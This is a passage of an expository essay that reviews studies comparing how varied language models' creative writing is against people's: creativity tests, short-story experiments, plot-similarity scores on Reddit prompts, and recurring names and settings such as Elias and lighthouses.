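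Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when a smaller group of models had to name "a precious stone". A percentage from one phrasing may therefore be a poor guide to how models would respond to another. The census is also only in English.

### Whether the tests measure creativity

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew random nouns from a dictionary database and scored them on the unrelated-words test. No family of models beat the random words at any temperature. Schapiro and colleagues did even better with a short program that picks words by their embedding distances, which scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. The test rewards only distance between words, whereas psychologists usually require a creative idea to be appropriate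 as well as new.

The tests are not strong measures of creativity in people either. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between scores for naming unrelated words and scores for listing alternative uses. Scores for alternative uses correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report.

These are good reasons to distrust the originality scores, but they weaken Wenger and Kenett's main finding much less. That finding is only that different models give more similar answers than different people do, which can be true even if the tests don't measure creativity at all. Wenger and Kenett also say that similar answers on certain creativity tests do not prove that models give similar answers whenever someone asks them to be creative.

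The objection does weaken one step in their argument. They took the similar originality scores as evidence that a difference in originality could not explain the difference in variability, but that inference fails if the scores do not measure originality in models. The unrelated-words test has a further problem. Some lists score better than others, and models that are good at finding high-scoring lists might converge for that reason. The alternative-uses and word-chain tests have no best answer to converge on, and their gaps in variability are larger.

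### From word lists to literary writing

Schapiro and colleagues compared the test scores of 55 models with their available results on other benchmarks. Scores for unrelated words had correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 with three measures of creative writing. The lowest correlation was with the only measure based on people's votes. Models judged the other two, and their judgments can differ considerably from those of human readers.

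None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts were. Scores on the test that asks for unrelated words had correlations of 0.30 and 0.06 with variety on two benchmarks. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 25 models, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the unrelated-words test, yet it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

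The similarity between models' answers is more relevant to literature than their scores are, though only indirectly, since a list of uses for a fork has no plot or narrator. Stories and poems contain many small choices like those in the census, such as which tree stands by the house. Suppose a story needs ten such details, and each is the most common answer 69% of the time for models and 36% for people. Two models' stories would share the most common answer for about five of the ten details (10 × 0.69² = 4.8), and two people's stories for about one (10 × 0.36² = 1.3).

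In real stories, each detail depends on the others. A story set in a desert is unlikely to have an oak, so two models that chose different settings would also differ in other ways. If they chose the same setting, they would probably share more details than the calculation suggests.

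## Five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 models

Psychologists also test creativity by giving people three words and asking them to write a creative story of about five sentences that includes them. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas gave this task to 60 people and 60 language models in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (November 2024, final version 2025). The study is close to a fair test of spontaneous writing because ordinary people and models answered the same short request.

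The researchers asked people to write a story of at most five sentences that used three given words "in unconventional ways or settings" and did not follow the obvious plot. The instructions began with an example of what to avoid, such as using "car", "wheel" and "drive" to write about going for a drive with your hands on the steering wheel. For "stamp", "letter" and "send", the obvious plot was stamping a letter and sending it. The other sets were "petrol, diesel, pump" and two whose words have little to do with one another, "gloom, payment, exist" and "organ, empire, comply".

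The people were fluent English speakers in the UK, recruited through Prolific, with an average age of about 39. The researchers dropped one for not following the instructions. The paper mentions no time limit and does not report how long anyone took, so some participants may have planned or revised. The instructions also told them to reject their first idea, which is nearly the opposite of writing on impulse.

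The models received the same text and wrote at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They ranged from a version of Llama with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to one with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model wrote one story per set of words, so any sameness among the stories for a set is between different models. But many of the models were different sizes of the same product, so they were less independent of one another than 60 strangers are. The researchers kept only stories of three to seven sentences, which left 208 by people and 223 by models.

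### Novelty, surprise, diversity and complexity

The researchers calculated several scores for each story.

| Measure | What it compares | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Different word sequences with all word sequences, for runs of one to five words | People |
| Semantic diversity | A story's embedding with those of other stories using the same three words | People |
| Novelty | The spread of meaning among a story's main words with the average spread | People |
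| Surprise | The spread of meaning in each sentence with that in the sentence before | People |
| Complexity | Number of different words, sentence length and grammatical structure | Models |

Novelty and surprise need more explanation, because the calculations are some way from what a reader would mean by those words. If D is the average embedding distance between the content words in a text, then

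novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

surprise = 2 × the mean of |D(sentence) − D(previous sentence)|

The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a negative difference, so a story with unusually closely related words can score as high for novelty as one with unusually unrelated words. Averages over fewer words also fluctuate more, and models wrote longer stories in longer sentences, so people's scores may be higher partly because their texts were short. The surprise gap was statistically significant for all four sets of words, but the novelty gap was significant for only three.

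The diversity results are better evidence. The models' stories are longer, which could explain some of the lexical gap but cannot explain the repeated phrases. "In the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the models' stories, and "in the heart of a" occurs 20 times. No five-word phrase occurs more than twice in the people's stories. The four phrases that Ismayilzada and colleagues list as most frequent in the people's stories, such as "went to the petrol station", all contain one of the required words. None of the four listed for the models contains a required word, so the task did not supply those phrases.

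A clustering program also found more themes among the human stories. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to summarize the collections, it described the models' stories as about magical transformations or mysterious transactions, and the people's as about human nature, relationships and responsibilities. People's stories became more varied when the three words were unrelated, such as "organ", "empire" and "comply", but the models' stories did not.

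### Experts, other readers and models as judges

The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, who rated all 431 stories. The non-experts were 96 people from Prolific, who rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all 431. Each cell of the table shows the average rating out of 5 for people's stories, followed by the average for models' stories.

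| Quality | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58, 2.33 | 2.45, 3.65 | 2.41, 4.26 |
| Originality | 3.96, 2.70 | 2.48, 3.47 | 2.33, 4.22 |
| Surprise | 3.20, 1.68 | 2.21, 2.96 | 2.01, 3.74 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87, 2.17 | 2.70, 3.33 | 2.86, 4.14 |

On every quality, the experts preferred the people's stories and the other two groups preferred the models' stories. The differences are large for a five-point scale. Each group's ratings of the different qualities were highly correlated, though, so the four rows are not independent findings. The judges seem mostly to have liked or disliked a story as a whole.

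To explain the split, the researchers tested which of the calculated scores predicted the creativity ratings. For experts, the best predictor was a story's distance from the other stories with the same three words (coefficient 0.56), while the number of different words made almost no difference (0.03). Non-experts and models tended to give higher ratings to stories with more different words (0.37 and 0.42) and lower ratings to stories that were more distant from the others (−0.32 and −0.58). Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that elaborate language can look like creativity to an untrained reader, whereas experts respond to unusual content. The calculated scores agree with the experts except on complexity, where the models scored higher.

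This explanation is plausible, but the analysis cannot establish it because it does not control for whether a person or a model wrote each story. Suppose a judge preferred the models' stories for another reason, such as their magical settings. Those stories also have larger vocabularies and are more alike, so the analysis would give the judge a positive coefficient for vocabulary and a negative one for distance, even if neither had affected the ratings. Running the analysis separately on the human stories and the model stories would be a much better test.

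When asked how they told the two kinds of story apart, the non-experts called the models' stories "verbose" and "far-fetched", with "lots of pointless adjectives", and the people's "relatable" and "more enjoyable". These comments also cast some doubt on the idea that they were simply impressed by long words. They may have thought far-fetched stories were more creative without liking them better, since the instructions called for something unconventional, but that would not explain why they also rated the models' stories as more effective.

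The model judges may also have been favouring their own writing. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite research showing that models do this, and the 60 models included versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. As with the Persian sentences, high marks from a model are a poor guide to what readers think.

The experts' ratings may depend on how much they read as well as on their training. They read 223 stories by models, and a story set in the heart of a bustling city must seem less original after dozens like it. The 96 non-experts read only about 14 stories each (273 × 5 / 96). Researchers could separate the two effects by showing each expert just one story, or by having some of the non-experts read all 431.

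### Guessing who wrote a story

The judges also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each story. Experts were right 94% of the time, non-experts 81% and models 71%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The experts' accuracy is some evidence that chatbots did not write many of the supposedly human stories. Even if all the experts' mistakes had been about those stories, they would have attributed only about one in eight of them to a machine.

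The 81% figure for non-experts probably overstates how accurate a single reader is. The researchers used the most common of the five answers for each story, so the figure is likely the accuracy of a majority vote. If each reader were right 68% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right 81% of the time. Voting helps less when readers make the same mistakes, so a single reader's accuracy was probably between 68% and 81%.

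Most non-experts could therefore recognize the models' stories and still rated them as more creative. But all of these judges saw several stories, which makes it easier to recognize a model's, and the experts read more than 200. For example, the two versions of "in the heart of" occur 53 times in the models' 223 stories. If no story contains the phrase twice, about 24% of the stories have it. Someone who reads one of these stories will probably not see the phrase, but someone who reads seven has an 85% chance of seeing it at least once and a slightly better than even chance of seeing it more than once.

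For *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025), 100 German students each wrote an entertaining story of up to 400 words about a topic such as a creative saleswoman. They had 50 minutes in a supervised room, on computers without internet access. In September 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a story for each of the same 100 topics. Each of 380 readers then judged only one story, and the researchers did not mention AI until the end.

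Readers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a computer program had written the story. ChatGPT's stories averaged 4.52 and the students' averaged 4.23, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The estimated difference was 0.56 points for readers one standard deviation above the average level of chatbot use and practically zero for those one standard deviation below. This contrast also narrowly missed significance, so the evidence that heavy users were better at telling the stories apart is only suggestive.

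Other research has found similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which people judging whether a human or a model wrote short self-descriptions were right 50–52% of the time, and another in which readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time. It also cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day can identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

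A single short text by a model can pass as a person's, at least with a reader who sees only that text and has little experience of chatbots. GPT-3.5 could already do this in 2023. The readers most familiar with chatbots are much harder to fool. The two experts were 94% accurate, although their sample included some very small models whose stories may have been easy to spot.

The model can succeed in this way even if its texts vary little. Readers in the German experiment rated the novelty of ChatGPT's stories and the students' stories almost equally, at 4.08 and 3.99 out of 7. But the two collections differed in their use of first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my", which made up 2.81% of the words in the students' stories (standard deviation 3.96) and 0.21% in ChatGPT's (standard deviation 0.44). Some students told their stories in the first person and others did not, while ChatGPT almost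 never did. A reader of a single story could not have seen this pattern, because plenty of people also write in the third person.

The pronouns also seem to have affected how absorbed readers were. Readers were slightly more absorbed in the students' stories (an average of 4.90 out of 7) than in ChatGPT's (4.65), and Appel and colleagues found that the difference in pronouns could account for most of this gap. Readers enjoyed the two kinds of story equally. The five-sentence stories show the same contrast in point of view, with people writing almost exclusively in the first or second person and models tending to use the third.

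### Stories about loving an artificial human

Longer stories on a single theme make the difference in variety easier to see. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), published in October 2024, compared 250 stories by American crowdworkers with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story continued one of two openings. In both, a human creates an artificial human, but in the first the creator falls in love with it and in the second someone else does. Both are versions of the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who loves his own statue.

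The people wrote in June 2019, before crowdworkers had access to language models, and had to write at least 1,000 characters. Eight wrote comments on the topic instead of a story and eleven copied some of their material from the internet, so the collection is an imperfect record of spontaneous fiction. In March 2023, each model wrote 20 stories for each opening at the default settings. Beguš told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that she wanted to study "averageness", since most people are not professional writers.

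People took the openings in many directions. In one story, a widower buys his android the clothes his dead partner used to wear. In another, a man and a woman each build a perfect companion, and the two companions meet while shopping and leave together. In a third, an inventor sells his android to an admirer for $50 million, has the man killed a week after the wedding and takes the android to Bermuda. Loneliness appears in 25 of the human stories and grief in 11, but neither appears as a theme in the models' stories. Many of the human stories were clumsy, with misspellings and little structure, and Beguš considered the weaker ones no better than the models'.

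The models' stories typically began with "Once upon a time" and a brilliant scientist in a futuristic city. The GPT-4 stories all followed the same general outline. They introduced the setting and characters, described the relationship, raised an ethical worry, added a complication, resolved it and ended with a lesson such as "love knows no boundaries". Only a few stories departed from this plot in any interesting way, for example by having the creator seek immortality to stay with the artificial human.

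GPT-4's stories were more varied than the human ones in their characters' genders, but less varied in their plots. Ten of its 40 stories (25%) had a same-sex couple, compared with 7.3% of the human stories, and 21 (52.5%) had a female creator, compared with 10%. Beguš suggests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be more egalitarian.

Beguš judged the themes and plots by reading the stories herself, knowing who had written them, and did not calculate how similar they were. The models' stories were also not entirely independent, since one continues the story generated just before it, with the same characters, even though the two came from separate chats. Neither problem is likely to explain why 40 stories had the same outline.

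These results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they were in early 2023. When Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, its stories had more dialogue and more specific characters. Some opened in the middle of the action, and one was set in San Francisco instead of an invented city. She also generated 50 stories with Meta's Llama 3 and found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. In the pair she prints side by side, an engineer builds an artificial human and a friend falls in love with it. Both stories mark that change with the phrase "As the days turned into weeks".

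### Newer models and trained readers

No one appears to have repeated either experiment with chatbots from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether experts would still recognize 94% of five-sentence stories. Newer models have become better at writing individual texts. Readers in the 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues gave stories by five recent models about the same marks as human ones.

Expert readers' preferences can also change. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes blind comparisons of excerpts by models and by writers with a graduate degree in creative writing. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert and general readers' preferences about writing quality differed by 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of texts, the gap fell to 6.7 points. Experts moved 44.9 points toward the machine-written excerpts, and general readers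 moved 12.9 points. Fine-tuning may have removed the clichés and ornamental language that had helped experts recognize the models' writing.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which made the same kind of comparison, the models received extra training on the complete works of each author they imitated. A chatbot given a one-line request has had no such training. The result therefore weakens the idea that trained readers will always see through machine-written prose, but it does not show that they would accept a chatbot's default style. It also does not show greater variety, since a model trained to sound like one author could write convincing excerpts that all resemble one another.

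The one-word answers and the metaphors for time suggest that variety has improved less clearly than quality. But those tasks are much shorter than a story, and a model could choose the same tree or metaphor every time and still invent different plots.

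## Plots written from the same Reddit prompts

Repeated plots are easiest to spot when many stories continue from the same opening. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up" and collected 100 continuations. In the story, a man hurrying to the station in a town he barely knows asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled this ending. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery was a landmark in 16.

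Any one of these endings would seem reasonable on its own, but the same directions recurred in different words, and nothing in Kafka's opening suggests the second left.

### The Sui Generis score

Xu and colleagues devised a score for how rarely a model repeats each part of a plot. They called it Sui Generis, Latin for "of its own kind". The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut a story into segments of 50 words.
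2. At the end of each segment, have a model write 20 new continuations of the story so far.
3. For each later segment, ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a similar plot element, ignoring details such as names. The share that do is the echo score, p.
4. Average −ln p over all the earlier starting points, giving more weight to the earliest.

As a formula, the score of segment i is

SGᵢ = Σ λʲ (−ln pᵢⱼ) / Σ λʲ

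where pᵢⱼ is the echo score of segment i among the continuations that start after segment j, the sums run from j = 1 to i − 1, and λ is 0.9. The early starting points count for more because a model that reaches the same event from very little context was likely to write it anyway.

In one of the Reddit prompts, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. Suppose, using invented counts, that the third segment of a story reveals an unconscious driver, and that a driver also appears in 5 of the 20 continuations from the first segment and 10 of the 20 from the second. The values of −ln p are 1.39 and 0.69, so the score is (0.9 × 1.39 + 0.81 × 0.69) / (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.06, which is low.

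If only one of 20 continuations contained the driver at each point, the score would be 3.00. If none did, p would be zero, which has no logarithm. The highest score in the published examples is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the researchers evidently replaced zero with one in a million. The score therefore rises by only 3 points as the number of echoes falls from twenty to one, but by almost 11 more when it falls from one to zero. As a result, an average score mostly reflects how often a segment had no echo.

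### Human stories and model continuations

Xu and colleagues scored 50 Reddit stories and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same starting points. The human texts scored significantly higher in both collections. They scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's stories, which implies that the share of comparisons with at least one echo was roughly 50 percentage points higher for Llama 3.

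Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a model's story should resemble that model's own continuations more than someone else's story does. To measure this effect, the researchers scored some of Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, so most of the echoes were plot elements that both models tended to write.

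GPT-4 judged fairly well whether two passages shared a plot element. On 20 pairs, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average judgment of four people, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity. The scores also correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four readers found the segments of nine Llama 3 stories.

The main weakness of the score is that it compares each human story only with what a model would write, so it cannot measure how much people's stories differ from one another. In one of the human stories, somebody slips a note that says "DUCK!" under every door in an apartment building. The neighbours gather in the corridor, the last door opens, and a woman holds up a paper that says "Goose". This ending scored 13.82, so it had no echo in GPT-4's continuations. But Duck, Duck, Goose is a well-known children's game, and other people who saw the prompt may well have thought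 of the same joke. Measuring the differences between people's stories requires at least two human stories for each prompt.

### Choosing the closer of two stories

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, chose 44 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words that had at least 100 upvotes. The two stories had to appear within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have changed a story after reading the other's. Ten models then wrote two stories each for every prompt. The models received the prompt and a word range but no example stories.

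Four of the models were leading models of early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5). Three were mid-sized models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3), and the other three were versions of a small OLMo 3 model from successive stages of post-training.

The comparison uses triplets, in which a judge reads a reference story and two candidates, then chooses the one whose narrative is closer to the reference. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, developed the method for a competition on story similarity. In their example, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds and returns it. The ring story is closer because a stranger returns the lost object, as in the reference, even though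 a backpack is more like a purse than a ring is.

Judges consider a story's abstract theme, the order of its events and its outcome, and decide for themselves how to weigh them. They ignore style, names and the concrete setting. People choose between two candidates more consistently than they rate similarity on a scale, where one person's 3 may be another's 4, but the choice is still difficult when the candidates are about equally close. In the competition, Hatzel and colleagues kept only triplets for which two language models chose different candidates, and pairs of human judges agreed on 67% of them. The judges also chose the first candidate about 58% of the time.

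When all three stories come from one prompt, the same-prompt floor is not a problem either, because it applies equally to both candidates. Studies without such triplets need another baseline. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five models on 213 features of plot, character and narration. Two models' stories were about 41% closer when written from the same prompt than from similar but different prompts. Without human stories written to the same prompts, that figure cannot show whether models converge more than people do.

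### One hundred triplets judged by people

D K and Hatzel had two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judge each of 100 triplets, using stories by six of the ten models. The two judges chose the same candidate 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the table, A, B and C stand for any three different models.

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Preferred candidate | Judges agreed |
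|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Person, model B | 28 | Model B, 91.1% | 89.3% |
| Model A | Person, model A | 7 | Model A, 100% | 100% |
| Model A | Model A, model B | 18 | Model A, 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Person | Person, model A | 11 | Model A, 72.7% | 100% |
| Person | Models A and B | 11 | – | 72.7% |
| Model A | Models B and C | 25 | – | 76.0% |

The first row is the best evidence that different models write similar stories. Two judges decided whether a model's story was closer to a different model's story or to a person's. The percentages imply that both chose the model's story in 24 of the 28 triplets, both chose the person's in one, and they disagreed on three. The third row shows that stories by the same model are even more alike, since the judges usually chose a second story by the same model over one by another model.

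The result in the fourth row is more surprising. When the reference was a human story, judges usually found a model's story closer to it than another person's. But the 72.7% figure comes from only 11 triplets: the model's story was judged closer in eight and the human story in three. If the two were equally likely to be judged closer, the model's story would win eight or more triplets by chance about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's share is 39% to 94%. On their own, the human judgments barely support the claim that people's stories are closer to models' stories than to one another.

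### The automatic comparison

To judge many more triplets, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarize each story's theme, events and outcome. They turned the summaries into embeddings and chose the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. It did no better than chance when a person wrote the reference and two different models wrote the candidates, but it agreed with the judges on nine of the 11 triplets in which people wrote both the reference and one of the candidates.

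The full comparison covers 53,240 triplets, each with a reference story and two candidates. Self-similarity is the share of triplets in which a second story from the same source is closer to the reference than a story from another source. It was between 80% and 90% for most of the leading and mid-sized models, 73.9% for Kimi K2.5, and 30.8% for people. In the other 69.2% of the human triplets, a model's story was closer to the human reference than the second human story was. When the reference was by a model and one candidate was by a person, the human story was closer 9.2% to 16.8% of the time, depending on the model.

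The number of triplets exaggerates the amount of evidence, because the same 968 stories recur in them. The human figure comes from 880 triplets but only 44 pairs of human stories, one pair for each prompt. Even if each prompt counts as a single yes-or-no observation, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which puts human self-similarity between roughly 17% and 44%. That range is still below 50%, the level at which people's and models' stories would be equally close to a human reference. This result supports the surprising finding much better than the 11 hand-judged triplets do, provided that GPT-5's summaries do not systematically favour models.

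D K and Hatzel also tried triplets in which every story came from a different prompt. This made the judgments noisier, since two prompts may be similar by chance, but the models' stories were still closer to one another. Asking the models for stories unlike the earlier ones and changing the temperature did little to reduce this similarity.

### The "mean" narrative

D K and Hatzel think that leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, a generic story that is fairly close to many human stories without having the variety found among them. A little geometry explains how a human story can be closer to a model's story than to another person's. Treat each story as a point, so that similar stories are near each other. Let σ² be the average squared distance of human stories from their own centre, τ² the same quantity for models' stories, and δ the distance between the two centres. For stories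 drawn independently, the average squared distances are

- 2σ² between two people's stories,
- σ² + τ² + δ² between a person's story and a model's,
- 2τ² between two models' stories.

A person's story is therefore closer on average to a model's story than to another person's whenever τ² + δ² is less than σ². If σ² is 10, τ² is 2 and δ² is 3, the averages are 20 for two human stories, 15 for a human story and a model story, and 4 for two model stories. The models' stories are much alike and lie near the middle of the human ones, so a typical human story is closer to them than to a second human story. This can be true even if the models don't write as people do. If δ² rose to 8, the first two averages would both be 20, and a human reference story would be equally far on average from human and model candidates.

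D K and Hatzel found a similar contrast when they compared people with each group of models separately. Here GPT-5 chose the closer story directly, and the researchers kept only the choices it made with full confidence.

| Models compared with people | Human self-similarity |
|---|---|
| Four leading models | 6.8% |
| Three mid-sized models | 21.6% |
| Three versions of small OLMo 3 | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that larger models with more post-training have moved toward the mean, while the small model's stories are far from human ones but still similar to one another. The order of the groups is consistent with that, although the groups differ in much besides size and training. Excluding the difficult triplets also makes the percentages look more extreme, though the researchers saw similar patterns without the confidence filter. GPT-5 was instructed to compare style and tone, which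 the human judges had to ignore, so some of the similarity it found may have been in the prose rather than the plots.

A simpler explanation is that models stick closely to the prompt. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018), which introduced the collection of Reddit stories that Xu and colleagues used, reports that under the forum's rules a story should take inspiration from its prompt but need not meet every requirement. If one person follows the premise and another departs from it, a model that follows it will write a story closer to the first person's. This would still produce a kind of mean narrative, but one based on the prompt's most obvious reading rather than on what people usually write. Two human stories per prompt are too few to tell what a typical human story would be.

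### Central and unusual human stories

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, had five models write Harry Potter fan fiction and compared the results with excerpts of the same length from a fan fiction archive. They counted a human excerpt as covered if at least one model story fell within a set distance of it. On average, a model's 2,000 stories covered 46.7% of the human excerpts, while 2,000 other human excerpts covered 88.5%.

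The models did worst on unusual excerpts, those far from the centre of the collection. The researchers also compared the excerpts one model covered with those it missed. The covered excerpts had more dialogue and more often featured familiar characters and places from the books. The missed ones more often included sentence fragments and characters from outside the series.

This is expected if models write near the middle of the human range. But the models were fairly small, and they had to write a complete story in 200 to 250 words, while the human texts were excerpts from the archive. That difference alone could account for some of the fragments. The finding about unusual texts is a little better supported because the researchers saw the same pattern in two psychological tests, one on uses for a rope and one on unrelated words.

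The results are similar for much longer fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared published short stories with stories of about 5,000 words by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each story was described by features such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices resolve the plot. The models' stories clustered apart from the human ones. Human stories also had rarer combinations of features, averaging 0.71 on a rarity scale, compared with 0.49 for the models' stories.

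The human writers in that study worked without prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash later read each published story and wrote a prompt to fit it, and the models then wrote from that prompt. There was only one human story per prompt, so the study cannot show how differently two people would have written from the same idea. It does suggest that the models' narrative habits persist when they have thousands of words to work with.

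### How spontaneous the Reddit stories are

The 88 stories in the triplet experiment are probably closer to spontaneous writing than published fiction is. They are short even for the forum, where Fan and colleagues found an average of about 735 words. But the 15-minute limit restricts only the time between the two posts, not how long either writer took.

The requirement of 100 upvotes matters more. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used the same forum to study which stories readers prefer, and required only 10. By then the forum had 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories, so 88 popular ones are a very small and selective sample. Votes also depend on when a story is posted, because early stories have more time to collect them. The writers were amateurs, but those who can please a large audience in 250 words have presumably practised.

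Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the more popular ones often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many of the others felt dry. Selecting for twists could make the human stories more varied than those of ordinary people, since a twist usually departs from the obvious plot. It could also make them more alike if the audience keeps rewarding the same kind of punchline. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, which may also reduce the variety. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

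The choice of prompts may also matter, because the experiment included only prompts with two short replies that became popular, which favours premises that many people enjoyed. Xu and colleagues found that prompts that led GPT-4 to less predictable plots tended to do the same for people, with a correlation of 0.48. Dull prompts might produce a smaller gap between GPT-4 and people, or at least less variety from both.

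The human stories date from 2014 to 2024, so not all of them predate ChatGPT. The models may also have seen some of them in training. D K and Hatzel argue that memorization would have made the models' stories more similar to the human ones, but when the reference story was by a model, the human candidate was rarely judged more similar to it.

Popularity probably doesn't explain the whole difference between people and models. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected five-sentence stories from paid participants, with no voting involved, and those stories also varied more than the models' did. A fair test of ordinary spontaneous writing would include both the popular replies to a Reddit prompt and the replies nobody upvoted.

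## Recurring names, settings and rhymes in 20,000 stories and a million poems

A Reddit prompt supplies a premise, which accounts for some of the similarity among the stories written from it. A request that says only "Write a story" leaves the characters, setting and plot to the model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent this request and four variants, such as "Please tell a story", to four models, repeating each request 1,000 times per model. Three were commercial models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the fourth was OLMo 7B Thinking, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The resulting 20,000 stories averaged about 640 words.

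The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has kept a lighthouse for forty years and climbs 212 steps every night to tend a captured nebula. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

At least one of those three words appears in 66.6% of the stories. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (2026) misread this figure and reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of them, though only about a quarter mention an Elias. Hamilton also exaggerated a little when he said in a local news report, *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), that models asked for a story "all tend to write the exact same one". The same report notes that the plots were not identical.

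### Choosing the eleven words

The most quoted result is that 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno chose the words in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4-nano copied out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions in each story, and the researchers checked that these were really in the text.
2. They split the phrases into single words. For each story and category, they kept the word that was most common in the whole collection.
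3. They dropped incoherent words and words that fewer than half of the models used. This left 71 names, 247 locations and 345 professions.
4. They used a changepoint analysis, which finds where a curve bends sharply, to separate a small group of very common words from the rest.

The eleven words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one location (lighthouse). Except for "keeper", each profession appears in less than 7% of the stories. Adding the next 50 words raises coverage to 98%.

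Because the researchers selected these words for being common in these stories, the coverage was bound to be fairly high. Any collection of stories has eleven most common names, jobs and places, and in stories by people they might include "John", "doctor" and "school". Hamilton and Mimno did not repeat the procedure on human stories, so there is no human figure to compare with 88.3%. The figure for "lighthouse" is more telling even without a comparison, because it is hard to believe that half of all people would include a lighthouse if simply asked to write a story, though no one seems to have tested this.

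### One favourite name per model

Hamilton and Mimno found little difference between the models in how often they use the eleven words taken together, but the models do differ on individual words. The next table shows how often five of the words occur per million words of each model's stories. The numbers are best compared within a row, because a hero's name may recur many times in one story.

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
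|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Elias is mainly Gemini's character, Mara is GPT's and Elara is OLMo's, while Claude hardly uses any of the three. The names therefore mostly show sameness within a model. The lighthouse is a better example of sameness across models, since all four use it often.

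All four models are small, which the researchers chose so that they could afford 20,000 stories, at a total cost of $180. They say that large and small models from the same family behave alike and that more complex prompts produce similar results, but give no figures for either claim. An earlier experiment suggests that the recurring details do change with the prompt. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), GPT-4o-mini titled 20 of its 50 Norwegian stories "The Whispering Pines", and 33 of the titles included "Whispering". None of its American titles contained "whisper", "secret" or "echo".

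### The search for a source

The simplest explanation would be that words like "lighthouse" and "Elias" are common in fiction. To test this, Hamilton and Mimno counted the eleven words in 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, and in 272,600 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. They also examined OLMo 3's public training data, which includes nearly four billion documents from the model's initial training, mostly written by people, and a much smaller collection from its post-training. They used a program to pick out the fiction. The table again gives occurrences per million words.

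| Word | Stories by the four models | Novels | Reddit stories | Fiction in initial training | Fiction in post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
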